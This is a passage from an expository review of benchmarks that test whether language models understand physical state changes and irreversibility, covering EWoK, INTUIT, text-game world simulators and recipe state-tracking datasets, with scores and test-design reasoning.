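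*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) includes physically impossible events in its 70 sets of phrases. One set describes baking a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. The study asked 149 people to sort the phrases as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense, and they did so consistently. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models also separated the four categories. However, the phrases did not set word association against physical possibility, and they concern whether an action can work rather than whether anyone can undo it.

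A model that fails such a comparison may still have the relevant information. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal state at the end of each sentence, using the baking phrases and others like them. They averaged the difference between two versions, for example the probable and the impossible, and used that average to classify new pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method did at least as well as sentence probability, including on the pairs designed to mislead by association.

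### Swapping the objects

A fixed list of minimal pairs can end up in training text. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses templates with slots for people, objects and places. The slots draw on more than 500 fillers, restricted where the meaning requires it, so that only something bouncy can fill the slot for an object that bounces. Filling each of the 880 templates in five ways gave about 4,400 items. The researchers also put the files behind access controls and asked anyone who trained a model on them to report it.

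Each item has two contexts and two possible continuations, which the benchmark calls targets. In one item, a piano stands in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. The targets put the piano on his right or on his left. A model gets full credit only if

$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

where C₁ is the context that fits target T₁, and C₂ is the one that fits T₂. Both sides of each comparison contain the same target, so its length and the frequency of its words cancel out. Having memorised a target does not help either, because it is right after one context and wrong after the other.

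The team tested 20 openly available models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and collected ratings from 1,262 people in the United States. Getting one of the two comparisons right earned half a point, so guessing would give 50%. People scored 95.1%. The best model, Falcon-40B-instruct, scored 80.1%, and Llama 3 70B scored 77.5%.

| Domain | Example of what an item contrasts | Model average | Best model | People |
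|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Polite or rude, so respecting or insulting | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Social properties | Dependable or not, so trustworthy or not | 83.9% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| Material dynamics | Fabric or liquid, so foldable or pourable | 81.6% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Social relations | Who pays whom, so who is the boss | 76.1% | 85.6% | 99.2% |
| Quantitative properties | Needs more or not, so too little or enough | 72.5% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
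| Physical dynamics | Rotating or not, so rolling or sliding | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Agent properties | Which object someone likes less, so which they prefer | 68.3% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Physical interactions | Dropped or lifted, so moving down or up | 67.2% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| Material properties | Can or cannot see through it, so transparent or opaque | 66.9% | 75.5% | 92.1% |
| Physical relations | Which takes up more space, so which is bigger | 62.7% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
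| Spatial relations | Left or right | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

Of the eleven domains, material dynamics comes closest to covering an action's preconditions, and physical interactions comes closest to covering its effects. None covers whether a change can be undone.

EWoK limits word association without removing it. Ivanova and colleagues tested a much simpler program that adds up the typical associations of the words in each sentence and ignores their order. It scored only 39%, so shared vocabulary alone does not solve the test. However, the language models tended to do better where this program did better, while people did not. The model phi-2 also scored anywhere from 69.6% to 77.1% when only the fillers changed, such as names or objects, which should not affect the answer. People's scores varied by less than two points.

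The human score is also an imperfect standard, because people often wrongly accepted that a bakery to the north of someone would be to the south once that person turned around.

These scores are from 2024, and the strongest models have improved greatly since then. In 2026 researchers were still using the benchmark on smaller models. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used it to track what models learn during training, and *Baby Scale* (2026) used it on models trained on the language that individual children hear. There seem to be no published EWoK scores for the strongest models of 2026.

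### Controls with the opposite answer

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues applied the same idea to short stories. In one, somebody either puts a fragile glass ornament down gently or drops it. The rest of the story and the four possible answers stay the same. A model that chooses "it broke" because the story mentions glass will answer correctly when the ornament is dropped and incorrectly when it is put down gently.

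The researchers wrote 24 templates without help from a language model, and a program turned them into 5,760 versions. The program varied names and objects, so it could replace the ornament with a china teacup, for example. It could also add a helpful sentence, such as one stating that the ornament was fragile, or a distracting one, such as a thought about buying a saucepan.

Some stories required inferring both what happened to the ornament and how its owner felt. The ornament was either dropped or put down, and was either valuable or worthless, which gave four combinations. Each of the four answers was correct for exactly one combination, so a model could not do well by always choosing the same answer.

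The study compared 147 people with four OpenAI models. On the control versions of the simpler stories, people scored about 86%, GPT-4o scored slightly lower, and the three smaller models scored 9 to 12 points lower. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and people grew by about 12 points when the story required the inference. All four models had particular trouble with what objects are for.

GPT-4o beat people by about 12 points on the control versions of the stories with two inferences. When a story required only one of the two inferences, GPT-4o scored about 1 to 3 points below people. Without the controls, a reader could have taken GPT-4o's overall score as evidence of better physical and social reasoning.

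GPT-4o also scored only 59% on simple background questions, such as which objects in a list were fragile. Prunty and colleagues note that a strong main score alongside weak background knowledge can point to a problem with the test. The models are now old, and no later INTUIT scores seem to exist. A broken ornament is a good example of irreversible change, but the questions are about whether the ornament breaks, not whether anyone can make it whole again.

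The humidifier questions in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* use a stricter version of this design. They add a second tool, a dehumidifier, for which the right answers are reversed. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than chance on situations with tools it had not seen, so the words alone did not reveal the answers.

That study also separated knowledge from a general reluctance to answer "yes". Of the 21 models for which it could measure this reliably, 18 answered "yes" less often than they should have. The researchers also asked 16 models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. Four of them mostly just preferred the word "no", and the other twelve were still too cautious about using the tool. A list of famous irreversible changes would overstate what either kind of model knows, because the right answer to "can you undo it?"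 would always be "no".

However, the scheme behind these questions can't represent an irreversible change, such as frying an egg. It describes each state as a position on a scale, for example from too dry to too wet, and each tool as something that moves the state in one direction. Any change can therefore be undone by moving the state back.

### Materials that nobody has written about

Another remedy is to invent the material. *Baby Scale* describes a benchmark, COMPS, that does something similar with made-up words. A model has to infer that an unfamiliar kind of thing has the properties of its category. The EWoK program can also replace the names of real objects with words like "florp".

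For irreversible changes, a question might introduce dorrin, a made-up soft paste that hardens when heated. In one version of the question, dorrin softens again as it cools, and in the other it stays hard. Mia heats a lump of dorrin and leaves it in the fridge overnight. Can she press her thumb into it in the morning? The answer depends entirely on which property the question states, and no training text can contain it because dorrin doesn't exist.

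The drawback is that the question now states the rule. A model that answers correctly can apply a statement about dorrin, but it may not know what heat does to eggs. A test needs both familiar and invented materials to measure what the model already knows and whether it can use what it is told.

A less artificial option is to describe an object without naming it. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) uses stories from a 2004 psychology experiment about home-made versions of a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In one story, Jane attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a long stick, and John later presses it against a spill. In another, the bundle is made of plastic bags. The model has to judge, among other things, whether John wiped up the water.

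GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3's. The set covers only three objects, and the original experiment was already almost twenty years old, so GPT-4 may have seen parts of it in training.

A question can also depend on the change without mentioning it. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) observes that raw eggs can be whisked but not sliced. Asking whether Lena can slice an egg for her salad after it has spent ten minutes in boiling water therefore tests whether the model has kept track of the egg's state. The question doesn't need the words "cooked", "raw" or "undo", so the well-known sentence about uncooking eggs is less likely to help.

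### Probabilities or answers

Researchers then have to decide what counts as the model's answer. They can compare log probabilities, as in most of the studies above, or put the question in a prompt and read the reply. The two methods can give very different results for the same model and the same items.

Ivanova and colleagues tested models on EWoK using both log probabilities and prompts. One prompt asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how much sense a context and target made together, and another asked which of two contexts fitted a target better. Log probabilities gave higher scores than prompts in nearly all cases. When prompted, many models gave the same reply to every item, such as "1".

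The scoring rule partly hid this because it gave half a point for a tie. When the team required the correct combination to get a strictly higher rating, Llama 3 70B scored 59%. MPT-7B scored 73% by log probability and 2% by rating.

Kauf also compared the methods on pairs like the one about the nanny and the boy. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, before and after training to follow instructions.

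| How the researchers scored the model | Base version | Instruction-trained version | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Plausible or not, with a definition | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Plausible or not, without a definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

One prompt beat log probability for the instruction-trained version, and the other prompts did worse. With that same prompt, two other models, Falcon and MPT, scored at chance. A low score on a prompted test may therefore mean that the model cannot handle the format. For example, GPT-3's agreement with people rose from 0.67 to 0.81 when Musker and Pavlick replaced the rating scale with yes-or-no answers.

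Log probabilities have problems too. *BLiMP-RO* notes that adjusting them for sentence length and word frequency can change the result of a comparison. Companies also don't always release them, so Musker and Pavlick had to ask GPT-4 each question ten times and count the replies. And comparing the probabilities of finished sentences leaves out any step-by-step reasoning a model would do before answering. So log probabilities suit base models, but a test of a current chatbot has to use prompts, preferably several.

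### A worked example with ice and eggs

There still seems to be no benchmark specifically for irreversibility, but the remedies above are enough to sketch one. It could start with two short statements, "the ice cube melted" and "the egg was fried", and ask whether a freezer would restore the original in each case. The answer is yes for the ice cube, assuming the water is still in its tray, and no for the egg.

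Paired scoring gives credit only when a model gets both questions right.

| How the model answers | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Is right 80% of the time, independently | 80% | 64% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8. It is also uncertain, because any set of questions is only a sample. For 100 pairs, the 95% interval is

$$0.64 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{100}} \approx 0.64 \pm 0.09$$

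or roughly 55% to 73%, which is too wide to separate two similar models. Halving the interval would take 400 pairs. Those pairs would also have to be truly different, since five versions of one template tell the researcher less than five separate ideas would.

Real errors may not be independent either. A model that answers 80% of single questions correctly could get both answers right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on whether its mistakes fall in different pairs or in the same ones. A model that leans towards "no" would be near the bottom of that range, because most of its mistakes would be on "yes" questions, and each pair has only one.

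Paired scoring catches a model that always says "no", but a model that has learned to link "melted" with "yes" and "fried" with "no" still gets every pair right. Adding an ice sculpture, such as a swan, to the test fixes this. Refreezing a melted swan produces ice but does not bring back the swan, as with the snowman. "Melted" now goes with both answers, so a model that relies on this link fails every pair made of an ice cube and a swan.

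Adding the swan, however, makes two of the three answers "no", so a model that always says "no" scores 67% on single questions. A fourth question, about a fried egg that has come out of the fridge and warmed up on the counter, makes the number of "yes" and "no" answers equal, because the freezer can make the egg cold again. Each answer is now right for one question about ice and one about eggs. If a model has to get all four right to pass, it has about a 6% chance by guessing and a 41% chance if it answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

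A model might still learn that swans mean "no". To prevent that, the test can keep the swan and the melting, and change only the container:

- The ice swan melted in its mould, which Tom put in the freezer overnight.
- The ice swan melted in a baking tray, which Tom put in the freezer overnight.

The question can then be whether Tom takes out an ice swan or a flat slab of ice in the morning. It no longer mentions undoing anything, and it makes clear that the swan matters, not just the water. It also works with both scoring methods: a chatbot can answer it directly, and for a base model the two endings can serve as EWoK's two targets, each of which should be more probable after its own story than after the other.

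The researcher should check such items with people before using them, because readers may picture a mould that leaks or a tray deep enough to hold a block. BLiMP did this kind of check by collecting 20 judgements on each pair in a sample. "Baking tray" and "flat" also tend to appear together in ordinary writing, so the test would need further versions with buckets, bowls and plastic bags.

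## Predicting what a single action does to an object

To work out whether Tom gets his ice swan back, a model first has to predict what a night in the freezer does to the water. More generally, it has to predict an object's next state from its current state and an action. This task covers preconditions and results in the table of five abilities.

### Rules written by hand

Early AI researchers wrote the answers down as rules. Clark, Dalvi and Tandon (2018), in *What Happened?*, describe a late example called ProComp, a program that answered questions about short texts on processes such as photosynthesis. It looked up each verb in a lexicon of 2,034 verbs, which the researchers had partly taken from an existing resource, VerbNet, and then corrected and extended by hand. Like STRIPS, the planning notation, the lexicon listed what holds before an event and what holds after it. It covered existence,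 location, size, temperature and phase (solid, liquid or gas). This is the rule for "carve":

> IF (Agent "carve" Product) THEN before: not exists(Product) & after: exists(Product)

ProComp could therefore infer from "Martha carves toys" that the toys existed after the carving but not before. The rule leaves out the wood, which is now in pieces. It would also wrongly imply that the carving in "Martha carves the turkey" created the turkey.

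ProComp handled persistence by carrying each fact forwards and backwards in time until another event contradicted it. It also used a few general rules of thumb, one of which treated an object as destroyed in the last event that mentions it, provided that at least two events involve the object and at least one acts on it. This rule works for the carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, but taken literally, it would also treat an egg that someone cracks and then fries as destroyed by the frying.

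Clark and colleagues compared ProComp with BiDAF, a neural reading program of the time, using F1. This score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. ProComp scored 74.8 and BiDAF 33.0. Much of the gap arose because BiDAF always gave exactly one answer. On questions with one right answer, ProComp scored 67.0 and BiDAF 62.2.

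ProComp failed on a text that described filling a tray with water, placing it in the freezer and closing the door. Asked what got colder, it gave no answer, because filling, placing and closing do not in themselves cool anything. BiDAF answered "water", which Clark and colleagues regard as a lucky guess from surface cues. Other mistakes came from gaps in ProComp's lexicon. It could not answer where evaporating water goes, because the entry for "evaporate" recorded a change of phase and temperature but not of location. Adding the missing change would be quick, but the freezer problem is harder to fix because no verb in the text describes the cooling, which depends on where the tray is and how long it stays there.

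### Asking which properties changed

Language models offered a way to avoid writing the rules. *EvEntS ReaLM* (Spiliopoulou, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2022) gave models a short text, an object and a list of attributes, and had them pick out the attributes that change. If a robot throws a mug to the ground, the mug's location, shape and composition change, but its temperature does not.

Their first set of questions, PiGLET, came from a simulated home with 8 kinds of action and 14 object attributes. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who created it, had reported in 2021 that a text-only language model predicted outcomes correctly 53.9% of the time. A model that had also learned by acting in the simulator reached 81.1%, which looked like good evidence that learning from text alone was not enough.

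However, Zellers and colleagues had given the text-only model coded lists of properties. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues described the situations in ordinary sentences, two text-only models reached F1 scores of 93.9 and 94.1, compared with 94.4 for the model with simulator experience. One of the text-only models was slightly better than the model with experience at predicting whether an object broke. The two studies used different measures and somewhat different tasks, so it is unclear exactly how much of the original gap came from the format.

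The high scores also call for some caution, because a simple classifier that used only words and short phrases reached 87.9. Most of the task therefore required little more than noticing the wording. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also trained their models on thousands of labelled examples from the same simulator, so their result shows that a text-only model can learn what actions do from labelled descriptions, but not that the model had already learned this from ordinary text.

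Their second set, OpenPI, came from WikiHow instructions and was much harder. The researchers trained models on 51 attributes and also tested them on 41 new ones.

| Model | How the question presented the attributes | F1, familiar attributes | F1, new attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | The same full list every time in training | 51.4 | 2.2 |
| T5 | Random groups | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| T5 | One at a time | 42.0 | 18.2 |
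| RoBERTa | One at a time | 46.6 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3, no extra training | A list, with ten worked examples | 29.7 | 17.7 |

T5 had seen the same list of attributes so often in training that it learned to ignore the list, and it kept outputting the old attributes when the list contained new ones. Shuffling the attributes during training corrected much of this without lowering the score on familiar attributes. A researcher who had tried only the fixed list would have concluded that T5 could predict almost nothing about a new attribute. The answer key was also incomplete. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked by hand the shuffled version's predictions on new attributes that had been marked wrong, and found that 41.5% were correct changes the human annotators had missed.

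The failures reported earlier were therefore partly due to the question formats. But the task is easier than it sounds, because a model only has to say whether a property changes. Heating an egg and cooling it have the same correct answer, since both change its temperature. A model could get full marks without representing the direction of the change.

### What the action does, and what happens next

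A stricter test also requires the model to predict the new values. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, based on 31 small text games about everyday tasks and school science, such as boiling water or mixing paint. The player types commands, and a program records the properties and contents of about ten objects. The researchers collected 76,369 transitions, each made up of a record, a command and the record that follows. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these, choosing for each verb up to ten in which the action changed something and up to ten in which it did not.

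The cases in which nothing changes partly test preconditions. In one game, for example, a player can put objects only into open containers, so a command to put a plate in a closed dishwasher should not change the record.

The benchmark separates two kinds of change. Suppose a cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The action-driven change is that the sink is now on. The environment-driven change is that water then fills the cup, without any further command. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on each kind alone and on both in a single step. They also varied whether the prompt explained the game's rules, and whether GPT-4 had to write out the whole new record or only the differences. This is how often GPT-4 was right when something changed, in whichever of those two formats worked better:

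| Rules in the prompt | Action-driven change | Environment-driven change | Both in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 77.1% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Written by a language model | 76.1% | 49.7% | 59.5% |
| None | 70.8% | 24.4% | 54.1% |

Scores for a single combined step are higher than those for environment-driven change because in many cases the action changes something and the environment then adds nothing. GPT-4 did much better when nothing changed. When it only had to list differences, it scored 90.2% for actions and 93.8% for the environment, since the right answer was an empty list.

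Heating is largely environment-driven. Once the player turns the stove on, the game raises the temperature of whatever is on it at every time step, or tick. Setting fire to something may take a command, but the burning object then has a number of ticks left, which counts down without further commands. Another counter records how long food has been too warm to keep, so food can spoil while the player does something else. Cutting, by contrast, is a direct result of the player's action. Several familiar irreversible changes therefore fall into the category that was harder for GPT-4, along with reversible ones such as warming a bath.

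GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors clustered in properties that need arithmetic, such as temperature and the time food has spent above its limit, and in a few that need other knowledge, such as a camera's aperture or whether a bulb in a circuit lights up. When it had to predict changes caused by the action and changes caused by the environment together, it often left environment-driven properties unchanged, even ones it got right when predicting only those changes. An error of this kind would be recording that a stove is on but leaving the pan on it cold.

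Some of these errors reveal little about physical understanding. If the game's answer is 55 degrees, a model that predicts 60 is marked wrong, just like one that leaves the soup cold. Without the rules, a model also has no information about how many degrees a particular game's stove adds per tick. The 24.4% in the bottom row therefore probably understates what GPT-4 could predict about heat. With the rules, the test mostly measures whether a model can apply the rules it has been given, much like the question about the invented paste dorrin.

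The published scores also do not separate changes that a player can undo from permanent ones. A lamp that comes on and a log that burns away both count as a changed property. Since the games are programs, a researcher could sort the transitions by searching from each new state for a way back to the previous one.

### Five hard games

Wang and colleagues also ran a small comparison with people. They took the five games in which GPT-4 had done worst at predicting action-driven changes, and from each they tried to draw ten cases that GPT-4 had got right and ten it had got wrong. Four of the researchers then did the task themselves, using the human-written rules.

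| Game | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bath water temperature | 99% | 60% |
| Metal detector | 86% | 50% |
| Mixing paint | 85% | 50% |
| Taking a photo | 83% | 0% |
| Clean energy | 50% | 35% |
| Average | 80% | 49% |

The researchers chose the cases in a way that fixed GPT-4's average near 50%, so the 31-point gap does not estimate how far people are ahead across all 31 games. The four people had also worked on the study, and other players might have done worse. The comparison still shows that impossible questions don't fully explain GPT-4's failures, because people solved most of the cases, including those in the photo game, where GPT-4 got nothing right. The clean energy game may be an exception, since even the researchers got only half of it right.

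### Later models on the same kind of game

Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark for the strongest models of 2026. The most direct follow-up, *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), used a model far smaller than GPT-4, with 1.5 billion parameters. It trained the model on example answers and then rewarded it for correct predictions on the games. The model's overall score rose from 7% to 63%, close to the 65% that the paper lists for GPT-4.

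Overall scores are misleading here. Wu and colleagues also report that their model was right in 34% of the cases in which something changed, against 52% for GPT-4. Their figures imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always copied the old record would get that score overall, only a few points below either model, while getting every real change wrong.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer commercial models on other text games, including ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (school science experiments). A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the game's next message.

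| Model | ALFWorld, no examples | ALFWorld, three examples | SciWorld, no examples | SciWorld, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 67% | 13% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 62% | 45% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 77% | 57% | 73% |

GPT-5's large gains from three examples suggest that many of its errors without examples concerned wording, because three examples can show how the game's messages are worded but can hardly teach a model how heat or water behaves. Li and colleagues also trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 40,000 recorded play-throughs per game. Both predicted more than 98% of messages exactly in both games. When these models simulated ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often as in the real game, even with room types that had not appeared in training.

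A small language model can therefore learn the rules of a simple world almost perfectly from text that records every action and every result, but ordinary writing leaves out many of them.

### How errors add up

A simulator's errors matter more when each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. Wang and colleagues applied this to GPT-4's best combined score:

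$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$$

After ten steps, the chance that the record has no errors is about 0.6%. With 90% accuracy per step it would be 35%, and with 99% it would be 90%. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, lists compounding errors among the main weaknesses of language-based simulators. It points in particular to work on web pages, where accuracy falls substantially as the simulation gets longer.

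The formula treats every error as fatal and every step as equally hard. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same 31 games to test whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could judge if a series of actions would complete a task. The number of steps was a weak guide to difficulty. Performance depended mainly on a few key steps, so a long task of easy steps could be simpler than a short one with a single difficult prediction.

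Li and colleagues tested how much prediction errors matter by letting AI agents act inside a trained simulator, then replaying the same actions in the real game. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions that agents chose in the real game in ALFWorld, and 91% as often in SciWorld. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the simulator predicted only 79% of individual messages exactly. Multiplying that rate over ten steps gives a 10% chance that all ten predictions are correct, yet the replayed actions still succeeded 67% as often, so many of the mismatches evidently did no harm.

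A model's errors about physical states also differ in how long they last. Suppose a pan of water has been heated but the model still records it as cold. If the pan then sits on the counter overnight, the water cools and the record becomes correct. If the model misses that an egg has cooked, the record stays wrong because no later kitchen step can make the egg raw again. Errors about irreversible changes should therefore reduce accuracy more over a long story than errors about reversible ones, although none of these studies tested this.

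### Tests from 2026

Much of the recent work on language models as simulators concerns software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, trains models to predict what a computer terminal, a web search or an Android phone will show next. The results are useful here because they cover newer models, but they involve no physical objects.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 such predictions. Each model received the full current state, the action and the code that carries it out. All seven were right at least 99% of the time when nothing should change, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should. When allowed to reason first, they were still right only 19% to 25% of the time in those cases. In a larger set, with 100 cases for each number of changes, the models got 53% to 81% right when one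 value changed, 22% to 39% when two did, and 1% to 6% when five did.

These scores understate how well the models did. Some of the required values, such as the exact time a task was completed, come from the computer's clock, and no model could predict them from the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their main scores still count such cases as errors, so a perfect score was impossible.

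In cases where the state changed, GPT-5.4 predicted the tool's message exactly 76% of the time but the new state only 23% of the time. It could correctly report that a task was done and still get the record of the task wrong. The clock values explain part of this gap. In a physical test, a model could similarly write "you fry the egg" and then describe the egg as still raw, so the test should check the state as well as the sentence.

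Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models very short stories about everyday situations, each with two possible endings. People chose the right ending 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. The stories also covered compass directions and what is in front of whom, so these averages do not measure knowledge of physical changes alone.

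One pair of stories involves a stove like the one in the text games. When the soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, people and models say the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table and Ali turns the stove on, the soup gets colder, but people and models often get this wrong. A second group of people retried some of the questions they had answered wrongly and tended to repeat their errors, so carelessness does not explain all of them.

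Cooling soup is an environment-driven change because nobody in the story acts on the soup. The stove is also a strong distraction. More generally, people were right in 92% of the stories in which an event should change an object's state, but in only 79% of similar stories in which it should not. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors most resembled people's, was also less accurate on the second kind.

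In the text games and software tests, models showed the opposite pattern and did best when nothing changed. The difference probably comes from the format. A model that has to rewrite a long record can leave most of it unchanged, which is usually correct. Studdiford and Lupyan instead offered two endings, and in the harder stories the familiar objects suggested the wrong one. A good test of physical change would need both formats, because a model that tends to copy the old state and a model that predicts that every stove will heat something would fail on different cases.

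### Models that write the rules

Some researchers now have language models write the rules instead of predicting each state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes the language model in such systems as writing the world model as a program. In *TESS* (2026), which simulates a home, a language model writes one short Python function for each type of action, such as opening or sitting, and another that checks whether the action is possible. The program then runs these functions to predict the next state, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

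Writing a whole world is harder. *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025) had GPT-4o write complete text games in the style of the originals, with mixed results. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for planning in a simulated kitchen, also relies on explicit preconditions and effects.

These functions resemble ProComp's entry for "carve", but a model can write them in seconds and can include details about containers and locations. They also make reversibility easier to check, because a researcher can read the code. If no function changes "cooked" back to "raw", frying is irreversible in that simulated kitchen. The code can still be wrong about the real world. For example, a badly written function for freezing might return every melted object to its earlier state, so freezing a melted snowman would restore it.

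## Following objects through recipes and stories

A model runs its function for frying once, but it has to keep the result through every later step. Recipe writers rarely repeat what has already happened. In *Dense Paraphrasing for Textual Enrichment*, Tu, Rim and colleagues (2022) filled in the ingredients, tools and places that 1,000 English recipes leave out. The recipes mention about 18,000 such items, and the annotators added about 15,000 more. For the instruction "sprinkle over apple", a reader has to supply the cook's hands, the cake pan, the cinnamon sugar mixed one step earlier and the resulting cake.

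Recipes leave out states too. In "chop onions, sauté until browned", the second instruction mentions neither the onions nor their chopped state. Most of the single-step tests gave the model the current state, but in a recipe it has to infer the state from earlier steps.

### Early systems

In *Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks*, Bosselut, Levy and colleagues (2017) built a network that kept a separate memory for each ingredient in a recipe. Each memory was a list of numbers, and the network learned a similar list for each of 384 cooking verbs. Given "wash and cut the beets", it selected the verbs and the ingredient, combined their lists and replaced the memory for beets with the result. It then used the new memory to predict changes in location, cookedness, temperature, composition, shape and cleanliness. Cookedness had only two values, raw and cooked, and the design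 had no rule against changing from cooked back to raw.

When a recipe mixes flour and water, neither exists separately any more, so the network was meant to overwrite its memories of both with the same new one. It identified 75% of the ingredients affected by a recipe step if they were still separate, but only 20% if the cook had already combined them. When the cook in one recipe topped a pizza with jalapeños, the network selected the jalapeños but missed the crust, sauce, cheeses, onion and chicken that the word "pizza" stood for. For the instruction "let cool" in a cookie recipe, however, it correctly selected all seven ingredients, which the recipe had last named four sentences earlier.

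*Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018) focuses on whether things exist and where they are. Its dataset, ProPara, contains 488 short paragraphs about processes such as photosynthesis. Each paragraph comes with a grid with a column for each participant and a row for the state after each step. In a simplified example, light, water and carbon dioxide stop existing when they combine into a mixture, and the mixture stops existing when it forms sugar. Anything a step destroys stays marked as nonexistent in later rows.

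The researchers tested whether models could identify if, when and where each participant was created, destroyed or moved. Their best model scored 45%, and they put the human upper limit at about 80%. A simpler model read each sentence alone and carried known locations forward as ProComp did. It did not treat "combine" as using up the ingredients of photosynthesis, so it kept the light, water and carbon dioxide in its grid after they had become sugar. Of 100 errors by the best model that the team examined, 37 involved a creation or destruction that the text left implicit, such as a generator using up its fuel.

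Such a grid cannot record that an egg has been fried, because the egg still exists and may not have moved. Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020) removed the fixed list of properties in *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text*. They created OpenPI, the collection of WikiHow changes that Spiliopoulou and colleagues later used. Annotators described in their own words what each step changed, giving values before and after. For example, rubbing half a potato on a car window to stop it fogging changes the window from smooth to sticky.

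Annotators recorded 29,928 changes from 810 articles. About 40% of the things that changed were not mentioned in the text, such as the knife that gets dirty when someone cuts a potato. Annotators who also saw pictures recorded slightly more changes per step (4.3 compared with 3.8) and noticed details such as the cut potato turning grey. A language model trained to produce these descriptions reached an F1 score of only 16.1, although the score depended partly on matching the annotators' wording.

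OpenPI covers far more kinds of change than ProPara, but many of them are easy to undo. The twelve most common adjectives in its descriptions are dry, empty, clean, wet, dirty, full, heavier, lighter, hot, whole, cool and cold. Of these, only "whole" usually involves a change that a person cannot reverse at home.

### An omelette in four steps

*A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* describes all the changes in a recipe with a single rule. The world state W is the list of food items that exist at a given point, each with its current condition. A step takes out the items it transforms, U, and puts in what they become, V:

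$$W_{t+1} = (W_t \setminus U) \cup V$$

Everything outside U carries over unchanged. This is how the rule works for a cheese omelette, leaving out the eggshells:

| Step | Taken out (U) | Put in (V) | World state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Two raw eggs, butter, grated cheese |
| 1. Whisk the eggs | Two raw eggs | Whisked raw egg | Whisked raw egg, butter, grated cheese |
| 2. Melt the butter in a pan | Butter | Melted butter | Whisked raw egg, melted butter, grated cheese |
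| 3. Pour in the egg and cook until set | Whisked raw egg, melted butter | Plain omelette | Plain omelette, grated cheese |
| 4. Add the cheese and fold | Plain omelette, grated cheese | Cheese omelette | Cheese omelette |

The raw egg leaves the list in step 3 and never returns. The instruction in step 4 doesn't mention egg, so a model that relies only on the words might lose track of it or still treat it as raw.

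The butter is different because the cook could put it in the fridge after step 2, which would replace melted butter with solid butter in the list. After step 3 this is no longer possible, because the butter is part of the omelette. Whether a change such as melting is permanent can therefore depend on later steps as well as on the verb and the ingredient.

The rule allows cooking to be reversed. An annotator could take out the omelette, put in two raw eggs and still satisfy the equation. The person or model that fills in U and V has to exclude this change.

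### A hundred Japanese recipes

Two annotators applied the rule to 100 recipes from cooking programmes on NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Professional chefs and editors had written the recipes to a common standard, so unclear instructions were less likely to cause errors. The researchers then tested language models with three tasks.

| Task | What the model has to answer | Number of questions | Chance |
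|---|---|---|---|
| Step reference | Which earlier step a hidden step number refers to | 33,106 | 35% |
| Ingredient usage | Whether an ingredient is still in its original state after a given step | 346 | 50% |
| Ingredient tracing | Which of the items now present contain a given ingredient | 333 | About 19% |

The step-reference questions needed no annotated states, so the researchers could draw them from about 25,000 recipes. A typical question might hide the number in "add the sauce from step 2", and the model has to work out which step produced the sauce.

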